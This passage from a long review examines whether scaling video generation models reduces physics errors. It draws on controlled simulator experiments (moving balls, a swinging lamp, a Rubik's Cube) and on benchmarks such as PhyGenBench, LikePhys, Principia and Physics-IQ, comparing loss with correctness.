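L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

According to this fit, the part of the error above the floor E shrinks by 46% on recordings from a real robot as compute rises from 10^20 to 10^21 calculations, and by 58% over the next tenfold increase. The team fitted four candidate curves to models of up to 2 billion parameters and compared their predictions for models of 4 and 8 billion. This curve's predictions were off by 0.0006 on the real recordings and 0.0014 in simulation, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary power law. The team chose this curve because it predicted the two largest sizes well, so its errors are probably a little lower here than they would be for new model sizes.

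The fit also implies that the models are close to saturation. At the largest budget, 9.5 × 10^22 calculations, the predicted error is only about 2% to 3% above the floor for the real robot and 7% above it in simulation. But the floor depends heavily on the choice of curve. For the simulated scenes, it is 0.171 with the better curve and 0.075 with the ordinary power law. The fitted floor also fell when Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and used sharper pictures, so it is a limit only for a particular training method.

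Models began to succeed at different simulated tasks, and stopped improving at them, at very different amounts of compute. They began to reach for a position successfully at around 10^20 calculations, and to do so while holding an object at around 3 × 10^20. Success at getting around an obstacle rose sharply near 10^21 and levelled off near 10^22, while pushing an object to a target did not work at all below about 10^22. With the two-step training, the obstacle task had shown no clear trend, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. A developer could not have predicted from a smooth loss curve when any of these abilities would appear.

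In the same study, models improved predictably with size when the fixed network was V-JEPA 2.1, but not when it was its predecessor, V-JEPA 2. The choice of fixed network may matter for generators too. Adobe's and Valeo's models both use the fixed compressor from Wan, so their fits can't show how the curves would look with a different compressor.

### How far the measurements support the 2024 claim

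For the designs that researchers have measured, developers can predict how much a larger video model will reduce loss, so these models do not "scale less cleanly" in that sense. Measurements in 2020 showed that the loss of autoregressive models falls along a power law as they scale up. Measurements since 2024 have shown the same for tuned diffusion transformers, including in tests on models four to eight times larger than those used to fit the law.

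A weaker version of the claim holds. Predictions for video depend on careful tuning, and the 9-billion-parameter driving model shows that a recipe can still fail at a larger size. Some methods from language models also work less well for video. Ge and colleagues found that adding experts saved much less compute than developers usually report for text, and that Muon, an optimiser borrowed from language model research, gave worse results than the standard one.

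The video scaling laws also come from fairly small training runs. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, the language model Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 calculations to train, around 600 times as many as the largest video run behind Adobe's formula. Language researchers have checked their curves at scales where video researchers have so far published only extrapolations.

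## Controlled experiments on whether lower loss means fewer errors

A developer who enlarges a video model can predict roughly how far its loss will fall, but lower loss may not mean fewer errors, such as objects vanishing. This is hard to test with ordinary footage because someone has to watch every generated clip for errors, and nobody knows exactly what is in the millions of internet videos used for training. Simulators solve both problems. A program can calculate where a ball should be and compare that with where the model put it, and researchers who generated every training clip know whether a test resembles the training data. Because the scenes are simple and the models small, these experiments can show what kinds of error scaling removes, but not how often a commercial generator makes them.

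### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion transformers on simulated videos of three motions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling in a curve under gravity. The training sets had 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the models had 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters. Their paper, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

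Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest. Every part of each model except the compressor started from random weights, so the model could not have learned the motion from other data. A program then located the balls in the generated frames, calculated their speeds and compared these with the simulator's.

In the in-distribution tests, the clips were new to the model, but their speeds and sizes were within the ranges used for training. Scaling greatly reduced error on these tests. For the ball at constant speed, the error was 0.022 for the smallest model trained on the least data and 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model trained on the most data. The measuring program itself has an error of 0.010 on perfect videos, so scaling removed about five sixths of the error that came from the model.

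Other tests were out-of-distribution, with speeds or sizes outside the training ranges. On these, the 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its in-distribution error. Scaling had no consistent effect. The 89.5-million-parameter model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model brought no improvement on the constant-speed task.

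On its project website, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* concludes that video generation fails to learn physical laws even with scaling. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that fairly small models trained on a limited range of speeds do not extrapolate beyond it. The training data for a generator trained on internet video probably includes balls moving at nearly every speed a user would ask for.

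Further experiments by Kang's team show that the model's errors depend on the size and position of the gap in the training data. In one experiment, the training clips contained only slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up to resemble the balls in the training clips. With a narrower gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Including clips from part of the missing range also helped, even though the total number of clips stayed the same. In the collision task, the model handled missing combinations of speeds well if the training data surrounded them, and made large errors only beyond the outer edge of the data.

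### New combinations of familiar objects

Most prompts probably ask for familiar things in an unfamiliar combination, such as a particular cup on a particular shelf. Kang's team tested this case too, using PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which objects fall, collide and roll. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. The team kept 10 combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per combination. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

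| Parameters | Combinations in training | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations | Fréchet video distance, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% | 22.1 |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% | 19.7 |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% | 18.7 |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% | 21.4 |

Training on ten times as many combinations reduced the error rate on new ones from 67% to 10%. The smaller model, trained on the same data, made errors in 24% of videos of new combinations. Errors on familiar combinations were rare throughout, so testing only those would have shown almost no benefit from either kind of scaling.

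Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add variety to the training data and not just volume. That seems sensible, but the experiment does not separate the two, because the set with ten times as many combinations also had ten times as many videos. The model also went through each video about 430 times with 6 combinations and about 43 times with 60, because training ran for the same number of steps in each case.

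The Fréchet video distance was again a poor guide to errors. For the model trained on 30 combinations, it was 19.5 on familiar combinations and 19.7 on new ones, but the share of wrong videos rose from 3% to 18%.

Some of the successes involved events that had never occurred together in training. One training set contained clips of a square moving while a ball stayed still, and clips of a ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The model could then generate both movements at once. Other errors occurred because the first frame lacked the necessary detail. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a difference of less than a pixel, which a larger model can't recover from the frame.

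### Copying the closest training clip

The errors outside the training range follow a pattern. Kang's team trained a model on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, then tested it on balls moving at 1.0 to 2.5, which it sped up. When the team added mirrored training clips, in which balls moved from right to left, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction after the opening frames.

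The researchers think the model matches the video to a similar training clip and continues it the same way. A slow ball moving right at velocity 1 may be closer to a fast ball moving left at −2.5 than a person would expect, because the two velocities differ by only 3.5. On this account, the model has learned a collection of cases without learning the general rule that a ball keeps its speed.

To find out which similarities matter most, the team trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a red square. The square turned into a ball. In all 1,400 tests with swapped colours and shapes, the object kept its colour and changed its shape. Similar experiments showed that the model preserved colour most reliably, followed by size, speed and then shape. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports that objects changed only slightly in size when colour and size conflicted,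 but changed greatly in speed when colour and speed did. The team suggests that the low priority of shape may explain why video generators often fail to preserve it. This is plausible, although real scenes offer many more cues than a plain coloured square.

Giving some models the starting speeds and sizes as numbers, and others a written description of the scene, did not improve predictions inside the training range. Outside that range, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the written descriptions made them much larger.

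*PhysWeep* (2026) examines the copying hypothesis in released video generators, where it is much harder to test. For one test of pendulums outside the study's chosen range, the researchers generated 110 clips with LTX-Video, but only one passed the checks for inclusion in the analysis. Researchers can't tell whether a model would copy a pendulum if it can't generate a recognisable one.

### Gains outside the training range

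*ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for scaling. The team built eight simulated environments in which robots do tasks such as pushing cubes, moving cloth and pouring water. A diffusion transformer receives the first frame and the robot's actions, and generates the frames that follow. The team trained models of three sizes from scratch in two of the environments. In one, two robot arms push a cloth over a ball, and the out-of-distribution tests change the cloth's size and starting position. In the other, a seven-jointed arm has to reach further in the tests than it did in training. The table gives the average squared error per pixel, in thousandths.

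| Parameters | Cloth, in distribution | Cloth, out of distribution | Arm, in distribution | Arm, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 million | 10.8 | 22.4 | 1.45 | 6.55 |
| About 600 million | 10.2 | 20.0 | 1.25 | 4.89 |
| About 800 million | 10.0 | 18.9 | 1.18 | 4.45 |
| Total reduction | 7% | 16% | 19% | 32% |

The larger models improved more outside the training range than inside it, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign that these models had learned more of the physical structure. But even the largest model's error for the arm was almost four times as high outside the range as inside it.

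The results show no sign that the benefit of scaling was running out by 800 million parameters. The researchers also see diminishing returns, because going from 600 to 800 million parameters helped less than going from 200 to 600 million, but the first step tripled the model's size while the second increased it by only a third. Per doubling in size, the arm's out-of-distribution error fell by about 17% in the first step and 20% in the second, and the cloth's fell by about 7% and 13%. These are rough estimates because the parameter counts are rounded.

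This result may differ from Kang's partly because the tests were less extreme. The arm's joint movements ranged from −0.95 to 0.58 in training and from −1.15 to 0.88 in the out-of-distribution tests, so training covered about three quarters of the test range. More data also helped here. In the environment with cubes, increasing the training set from 497 to 1,987 recorded runs halved the out-of-distribution error, from 5.89 to 2.95.

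These figures measure pixel error, which can miss the failures at issue. For pushing cubes, the final error was almost the same outside the training range (2.95) as inside it (2.92), yet Xue and colleagues report that cubes sometimes vanished abruptly in the out-of-distribution videos. Some of the water also disappeared when the amount was unfamiliar.

### What pretrained generators learn from a swinging lamp

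*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that video models only copy. The team adapted six existing generators, including Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small number of added weights on 5,206 simulated videos, using the ordinary loss, which has no physics term.

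They then checked three laws. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes at close to its natural frequency. Because it hangs on a rigid rod, it should follow an arc and rise at both ends of its swing. And wide swings should take slightly longer than narrow ones, according to

T(θ) ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the time a very small swing takes and θ is the largest angle of the swing in radians. The effect is small. With the full formula, a swing of 60 degrees takes only 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees.

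All six models reproduced the first law and five reproduced the second. The same five reproduced the third after receiving two seconds of correct motion, even though the departure from simple swinging made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. A model can therefore learn a small effect from a loss that averages over everything, at least if the effect recurs in every swing. Brief events were harder to learn. When a version of Wan trained on two further systems generated a block rocking and striking the floor, the block lost only about 31% of the speed it should have lost at each impact.

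The lamps directly test whether a model copies its training videos, because a lamp's length determines how fast it swings. The lamps in the training videos had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the closest training case would make the shortest lamp swing as if it were 0.81 metres long. Three of the models produced swings that matched a length outside the training range in every case, and a fourth did so in at least 33 of 36.

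The team also trained two models from scratch on the same videos. On cases similar to those in training, their error was about half of Wan's. But for lengths beyond the training range, their swings matched the length in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan's did in all 36. When a picture showed three hanging objects, both models trained from scratch merged them into one, because every training video had shown a single object in the centre.

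This comparison may explain much of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues, whose models also started from scratch. Pretraining seems to give a model knowledge that it can apply beyond a narrow set of new videos. But Wan's original training data probably contained many swinging objects of different lengths, so a test that differs from the lamp videos may still resemble that data. Li and colleagues did not vary model size either, so their results are stronger evidence that broad data helps than that more parameters do.

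A model that had learned the law also did not always apply it. When the video started from a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, HunyuanVideo left the lamp at that angle, as if there were no gravity. When it was instead given two seconds of real footage of the lamp swinging, ending in the same position, it continued the motion correctly. A single frame does not show motion, so the model has to infer that the lamp is at rest and about to fall, which only Wan usually did. Some of the physical errors in generated videos may therefore come from misjudging the starting situation.

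### A Rubik's Cube with the wrong colours

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare loss and correctness directly in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*. Their videos show a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube that starts solved and goes through nine turns listed in the prompt. The camera shows three faces, with 12 of the cube's 24 stickers. Stickers move out of view and come back, so a model has to keep track of hidden stickers, much as it must with a bottle that passes behind a box.

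The team trained diffusion transformers of seven sizes, from 20 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos, each used only once. The loss is the average squared error in predicting the difference between a clean video and noise, a common variant of the denoising loss. Frame accuracy is the share of the nine frames after each turn in which all 12 visible stickers have the right colour. The compressor, taken from Wan 2.1, preserved every sticker in the 100 test videos, so it can't be the cause of wrong colours.

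After 1.5 million training videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model. But its frame accuracy was only 3.67%, compared with 41.00% for the smaller model.

The larger model later overtook the smaller one. Guo and colleagues measure training compute in petaflop-days (PF-days), where one PF-day is 10^15 calculations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 calculations. At about 0.1 PF-days, the 70-million-parameter model got 44.6% of frames right and the 1-billion-parameter model got 0.3%. At 3.14 PF-days, the larger model reached 83.7%. That is still a small training run, with less than a third of the compute used to train the largest video model in Adobe's scaling law.

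The next table shows all seven model sizes after 5 million videos. The last column gives accuracy after the ninth turn when the model received the correct video up to just before that turn, rather than its own earlier output.

| Parameters | All nine turns | Ninth turn, own history | Ninth turn, correct history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 33.9% | 0% | 5% |
| 30 million | 42.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 70 million | 52.6% | 0% | 22% |
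| 120 million | 48.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 270 million | 63.6% | 3% | 38% |
| 550 million | 64.6% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 71.0% | 10% | 45% |

Scaling clearly reduced errors here as well as loss, although the 70-million-parameter model did better than the 120-million-parameter one. Training a model of fixed size for longer eventually helped little. Going from 5 million to 8 million videos raised the 120-million-parameter model's frame accuracy only from 48.11% to 49.33%.

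The loss can also mislead because Guo's team measured it with a correct history, which leaves out the errors that build up when a model continues from its own frames. The last two columns show that the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the ninth turn was 45% with a correct history and 10% without one.

### Why the cube is difficult

Guo and colleagues gave the same problem to transformers with only 2.8 million parameters, but represented the stickers as a list of colours instead of a video. The better of two versions got the final colours right in 99.86% of tests with 20 turns, so the rules of the cube are not what makes the video task hard.

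Hidden stickers are a large part of the difficulty. Showing all six faces in the videos raised a 270-million-parameter model's frame accuracy from 34.67% to 93.44%. In a separate test with 1,000 videos, another model made the correct ninth turn 80.6% of the time, but the stickers were all correct afterwards in only 0.3% of cases. A video with wrong stickers can still show a proper cube making the requested turn, so only a viewer who has followed the colours would notice the error.

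Accuracy also depended heavily on the model's design. Before the main experiment, the team trained nine models of about 95 million parameters on the same 1 million videos. Some generated the video in time order, one or four compressed time steps at a time, and others generated the whole clip at once, as a standard diffusion transformer does. The table gives their frame accuracy.

| Shape of the network | One time step at once | Four time steps at once | Whole clip together |
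|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, 512 units wide | 3.67% | 0.78% | 0.33% |
| 14 layers, 640 units wide | 24.33% | 1.67% | 0.56% |
| 10 layers, 768 units wide | 37.22% | 25.11% | 0.78% |

Changing only the order of generation raised the widest network's accuracy from 0.78% to 37.22%. This gap narrows with more training. The curves fitted to the main experiment imply that models generating the whole clip together get about 56% of frames right at 1 PF-day, but none of these models produced a video with all nine turns correct. These results give some support to the 2024 claim that video developers lacked a dependable architecture. Two designs with the same number of parameters can differ more in correctness than two models that differ tenfold in size.

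### Whether tuning explains the large model's slow start

Guo's team used the same learning rate and batch size for every model. They chose these settings by training a model with 35 million parameters on 32,768 videos, a tiny fraction of the number used in the later training runs. They picked the highest of the three learning rates and the smallest of the three batch sizes they tried, so even for this small model, the best settings may have been outside the range they tested.

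The training settings were probably worse for the largest model, which is 3.5 times as wide as the one used for tuning. The rules that Adobe's researchers applied to their models would cut the learning rate of most of its layers to less than a third of the value used. Yin's results also suggest a lower learning rate, and a larger batch for such long runs. A better-tuned model with 1 billion parameters might have learned the colours much sooner, so the experiment doesn't show that small models are the better choice on a small budget.

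Poor tuning is a weaker objection to the finding about loss. Whatever its settings, the large model had the lower loss at 1.5 million videos and still got nearly every frame wrong. The two measures might have agreed if every model had been tuned separately, but developers often compare models that are not equally well tuned, and choosing by loss can then lead them to the wrong one. The team trained each size only once, so small differences, such as that between the 70 and 120 million parameter models, may be chance. The difference between 3.67% and 41.00% is much too large for the choice of test videos to explain.

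### How much compute 98% accuracy would take

Guo and colleagues also asked how much compute it would take to get 98% of frames right. They took the best accuracy reached at each level of compute and fitted

error rate = A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute in PF-days. They fitted this curve twice, once to the middle third of the points and once to the final third, and extended both.

| Target | Estimate from the middle third | Estimate from the final third |
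|---|---|---|
| 98% of frames, one time step at once | 420,000 PF-days | 24 PF-days |
| 98% of complete videos, one time step at once | 1.4 × 10^14 PF-days | 249 PF-days |
| 98% of frames, whole clip together | 2.2 × 10^7 PF-days | 2.2 × 10^14 PF-days |

The two estimates in the first row differ by a factor of 18,000. The researchers convert them to about 1,100 and about 20 million hours on one H100 processor. Doubling the compute reduced the error rate by 14% in the middle third and by 50% in the final third, and nobody knows whether either rate would continue. The curves for complete videos are also based on only six points each. Guo and colleagues call these estimates illustrative, and they are too uncertain for a developer to plan a budget with.

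The general direction is easier to trust. Getting a whole video right is harder than getting most of its frames right. If errors on different turns were independent, a model would need to get each turn right about 99.8% of the time to get 98% of its videos entirely right.

### Teaching the model what it can't see

A different change to the training raised frame accuracy about as much as using a much larger model. Guo and colleagues trained their 20-million-parameter model to predict the colours of all 24 stickers before generating each part of the video. They added a second loss term that penalised wrong colours, and gave the generator the model's predictions for the visible stickers as an extra input. With the same 3 million training videos, frame accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. The ordinary model reached 67.1% with 550 million parameters and 30 times as much compute.

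During generation, the model used only its own predictions, without help from the simulator. The gain did not require feeding back the hidden stickers as well. It seems to have come from penalising wrong colours directly during training, whereas the usual loss treats a wrong sticker as one patch of error among many.

This method uses labels of physical state rather than scaling or feedback on finished videos. Such labels remain scarce for real footage. A simulator provides them automatically, and for a cube it is obvious what to record. For a kitchen, someone would have to decide which facts matter and then obtain them, including facts about objects the camera can't see. The researchers acknowledge that their sticker labels may not carry over to other settings and hope to find representations that models can learn for themselves.

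### When loss predicts correctness

In the cube experiment, accuracy generally rose as each model's loss fell during training. Developers can therefore use loss as a reasonable guide to whether a single model is still improving, provided that the tests resemble the training data.

Loss is much less reliable for choosing between models. Among the models of about 95 million parameters that generated one time step at once, the two best had losses within about 1% of each other, but one got 24% of frames right and the other 37%. A model can reduce its loss by drawing edges more sharply or by getting the colours right, and the average loss doesn't show which. The same problem arises when comparing models of different sizes.

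Held-out videos from the same source as the training data also can't show how a model behaves outside the range of that data. Kang's models were nearly perfect on such videos but still made slow balls speed up or turn around. The models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch had lower errors than Wan on familiar cases but failed more often on unfamiliar ones.

A model's error can also rise while it still follows the laws of physics. When Li's team removed some of the additions from one trained model, its error in the lamp's position grew 4.5-fold, yet it still followed all three laws. Most of the increase arose because the model made the lamp swing as if it were about 10% shorter, so its timing drifted away from the true motion. That drift would hardly matter in a film, but it would matter for a robot that has to catch the lamp.

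These experiments support the expectation that scale reduces physics errors, within limits. Larger models made fewer errors with new combinations of familiar objects, with hidden stickers and, in Xue's tests, somewhat outside the training range. But a scaling law for loss doesn't predict the size or timing of these improvements, so developers have to measure errors in the finished videos.

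## Errors of released video models as they grow

Researchers studying how errors change with size in full-scale video generators mostly have to use the models that developers release. A larger model often also has different training clips, captions and post-training, so ranking models by size mixes the effect of size with the effects of these other differences.

Data from Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) show how much these other differences matter. *LikePhys* measured how often each of twelve models treated a physically impossible video as more likely than a possible one, in twelve kinds of scene. CogVideoX-5B and CogVideoX1.5-5B are separate releases that both nominally have 5 billion parameters, but their error rates differ by an average of 26 percentage points per scene. The versions of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 and 14 billion parameters differ by an average of only 6 points. A comparison therefore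 has to stay within one release of one family to isolate the effect of size.

Two versions of the same model can differ in more than size. The 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 generates 121 frames at 24 per second, while the 14-billion-parameter version generates 81 frames at 16 per second. Such pairs are still the best evidence on released models, but there are few of them.

### Showing the event and getting the outcome right

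*Towards World Simulator* (Meng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts that each involve one physical law. One prompt describes an egg thrown hard at a rock and leaves the video model to supply the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes questions about the expected events, and vision-language models answer them for the key frame, the order of events and the whole clip. A separate score records whether the requested objects and action appear, so a video in which the egg bounces off the rock intact gets full marks for following the prompt and none for physics. The automatic physics scores agreed well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.81).

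Two versions of CogVideoX had these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Category | Following the prompt, 2 billion | Following the prompt, 5 billion | Physics, 2 billion | Physics, 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Optics | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Heat | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Material properties | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| All prompts | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

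The larger model removed about 39% of the shortfall in following prompts but only 10% of the shortfall in physics. The physics score depends partly on following the prompt, since a model that never shows an egg hitting a rock can't show the egg breaking. In mechanics, though, the larger model showed the requested event much more often but got the physics right barely more often. Human raters, who watched the videos for 64 of the prompts, also scored the larger model slightly higher on physics, at 0.37 compared with 0.31.

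Writing the outcome into the prompt helped about as much as using the larger model. When GPT rewrote the prompts to describe the expected process and result, the 5-billion-parameter model's physics score rose from 0.45 to 0.52. Its mechanics score stayed at 0.39, even though the prompts described what should happen.

Meng and colleagues concluded that scaling solves some problems but not those that involve motion, such as a bouncing football. This was a reasonable reading of the results in 2024, but one pair of models can't establish a trend, and the two versions ran at different resolutions.

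### Telling possible videos from impossible ones

Yuan's team measured error rates on videos made with simulation software, not on videos the model generated. This is possible because a diffusion model's loss can be computed on any video. The team made pairs of videos that look alike except that one breaks a physical law. In the impossible video, a ball may bounce back with too much energy, or a shadow may disappear. The team added the same noise to both videos, had the model predict that noise at ten noise levels, and compared the average errors. The model is wrong about a pair if its error on the possible video is at least as high as its error on the impossible one. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

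| Family | Smaller model | Error rate | Larger model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 48.0% | 14 billion | 43.8% |
| CogVideoX | 2 billion | 48.2% | 5 billion | 49.8% |

Yuan and colleagues' claim that larger models consistently do better holds for only one of the two pairs. In the other, the larger Wan model had a lower error rate in eight of the twelve kinds of scene and a higher one in three. Nearly two thirds of its advantage came from falling droplets, where its error rate was 15% compared with the smaller model's 33%, and rivers, where it was 64% compared with 78%.

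The larger CogVideoX model did worse in seven kinds of scene and better in only one, but most of the differences are tiny. For dropped balls, the published rates differ in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests around 60 pairs, so the gap between 38.3% and 41.7% would be only two pairs. It is safer to conclude that the extra parameters made no difference here than that they did harm.

This result is compatible with the gain that Meng and colleagues found for the same two models. Models earn credit on their prompts for depicting the requested scene, whereas the videos in each of Yuan's pairs look the same and differ only in whether the physics is right. A larger model that depicted scenes better but motion no better would improve on the first test but not on the second.

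The error rates may mislead if taken too literally. CogVideoX-5B assigned a lower loss to the impossible version of a waving cloth in 81% of pairs, far more often than chance would explain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion may sometimes be simpler to predict. If so, a low loss can mean that a video is easy to denoise rather than that the model treats it as plausible. CogVideoX1.5-5B had an error rate of only 23% for the same cloth, but it did much worse than its predecessor on rivers and moving shadows. The ranking of models by average error still agreed moderately with a ranking based on human ratings of their videos. The reported Kendall correlation of 0.44 means that the two rankings put roughly 72% of model pairs in the same order.

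Yuan's team also plotted error against the amount of training data. Models trained on more data tended to have lower error, but the relation was weaker than the one with model size, and both plots mix different model families. Processing more frames at once reduced the error of most models. Making a model follow its prompt more strongly had hardly any effect.

### Two objects under the same law

It is hard to check the speed of a falling ball in a generated video, because nobody knows the true scale of the scene. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by putting two objects in each scene and comparing their motions. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical slopes, for example, should arrive at the same time whatever the scale. The model receives a text prompt and the first frame of a real experiment, and software tracks both objects in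 the video it generates. For most laws the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are quantities that should be equal. If one block arrives after 20 frames and the other after 30, the score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. A video scores zero if the objects do not move in roughly the right direction. For projectiles and collisions, the score is instead the share of videos in which the correct object travels further. Real recordings score between 0.88 and 1 on all eight laws.

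The benchmark has 529 scenes, and the team tested two families at two sizes each:

| Law tested | Cosmos-Predict2.5, 2 billion | Cosmos-Predict2.5, 14 billion | Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Wan 2.2, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a bounce | 0.272 | 0.179 | 0.158 | 0.504 |
| Time of a fall | 0.378 | 0.365 | 0.220 | 0.540 |
| Sliding with friction | 0.078 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.709 |
| Rolling cylinders | 0.044 | 0.171 | 0.470 | 0.729 |
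| Range of a projectile | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Momentum in a collision | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| Stretch of a spring | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| Swing of a pendulum | 0.205 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.519 |
| Overall | 0.148 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.419 |

In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger Cosmos and Wan models scored better overall on physical consistency than the smaller ones. But the larger Cosmos model did worse on bounces, falls and collisions, and the larger Wan model did worse on collisions. The paper lists among its findings that a larger network does not improve physical consistency, which contradicts the overall scores. Its later claim that larger models do not improve on every law is more accurate.

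The size of the benefit is uncertain. The Cosmos models give the cleaner comparison because they generate the same number of frames at the same rate and resolution, and seven times as many parameters added only 0.05. The Wan pair gained 0.21 with less than three times as many parameters, but its models also differ in frame count and frame rate.

The larger Wan model scored 0.419, the best of the six generators tested, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash (0.409) and Veo 3.1 (0.379). These averages are so low that many videos probably scored zero because objects moved in the wrong direction or not at all. Otherwise, a score of 0.42 on the test of equal arrival times would mean that one block typically took almost four times as long as the other. The collision scores also suggest this, because even a model that picked the winning block at random would be right half the time. Some of the improvement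 with size may therefore come from getting objects to move at all.

A few of the zeros may occur because the model fails to infer that an object in mid-air is about to fall. It has to infer this because Thozhiyoor's team edited hands, strings and release mechanisms out of the first frame. The smaller Cosmos model sometimes let both balls hover. The same failure may explain why HunyuanVideo left the lamp hanging at an angle in Li's experiments.

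### Matching a recording of the real event

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested this more directly with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed each of 66 events twice from three angles. In one, a chain of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck, which stops the rest from falling. A model receives the opening of the recording, or only the last frame of that opening if it can't take video, and generates the next five seconds.

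Three of the four measures compare where pixels change in the real and the generated video. The first measures only whether a place ever changes, the second also measures when, and the third measures how much. If the real and generated motion each cover 100 pixels and 50 of these coincide, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%. The fourth measure is the average squared difference in colour. Two recordings of the same event never match perfectly, so the researchers scored the agreement between their two takes as 100%.

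The best model in early 2025 reached 29.5%. On a later, verified version of the benchmark, *Physis-Lang* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.0 for Veo 3.1 and 45.9 for the largest Cosmos 3 model. With additional training and more detailed prompts, the Cosmos 3 model reached 50.0. The early and later scores are only roughly comparable because the benchmark was revised, but the best models still appear to be about halfway to the level of a repeated experiment. Timing is a particular weakness. Veo 3.1 scored 52 for where things move but only 19 for where and when together.

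This kind of scoring needs no judge, so a video is unlikely to score well just because it looks attractive. But a video with a plausible outcome can still lose points because the real dominoes happened to fall differently, and a small object that vanishes hardly affects the score because it covers few pixels.

### Ratings by people and by other models

For more varied scenes, people have to judge the videos. In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 197 actions, mostly sports, and paid 12 people to rate the resulting videos from 1 to 5. The raters scored how well a video matched its prompt and, in a separate task without the prompt, how physically realistic it looked. A video succeeds if it scores at least 4 on both.

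The best model, Wan 2.1 with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 32.6% of prompts and on 22% of a hard subset. Bansal and colleagues chose the hard subset from actions that CogVideoX-5B failed. This puts CogVideoX-5B at a disadvantage, just as the selection of questions in TruthfulQA put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

Lu's team later ran the same Wan model on VideoPhy-2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. Its success rate was 57.0% overall and 43.8% on the hard subset. The two teams may have used different prompts and settings, but the change of judge probably explains much of the difference between their results. A developer who compared a small model rated by people with a large one rated by GPT-5.5 could easily mistake the effect of a more lenient judge for a benefit of scale.

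A larger judge is no guarantee of better ratings. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four vision-language models videos in which the two objects either obeyed or broke the law in question, and had them answer pass or fail:

| Judge | Correct answers, all laws | Correct answers, sliding blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 50% | 47% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 84% |
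| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55% | 50% |

The bigger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and Google's Pro model did worse than Flash, which is presumably smaller. Most of these results are close to chance. But the instructions were brief. For sliding blocks, the model was told only to check the sliding physics and that both blocks were of the same material, so a more specific question might get better answers. Such judges may also be better at spotting an egg that bounces off a rock than two blocks that arrive a few frames apart. Their scores for generated videos are therefore more informative about gross errors than about small ones.

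### Three sizes of Cosmos 3

Unlike the pairs above, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family has three models, with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, tested all three before and after applying their own method.

The method starts with captions that explain the physics of a clip, including the causes and effects of events. One model writes the captions, a second checks each statement against the video, and a third rewrites the captioning instructions to correct the mistakes. The team also used GPT-5.5 to identify the kinds of physics that a generator got wrong, collected 112,000 more clips of those kinds, and trained the generators further on 183,000 clips in total. When a user asks for a video, another model expands the prompt in the style of the captions and adds a list of errors to avoid.

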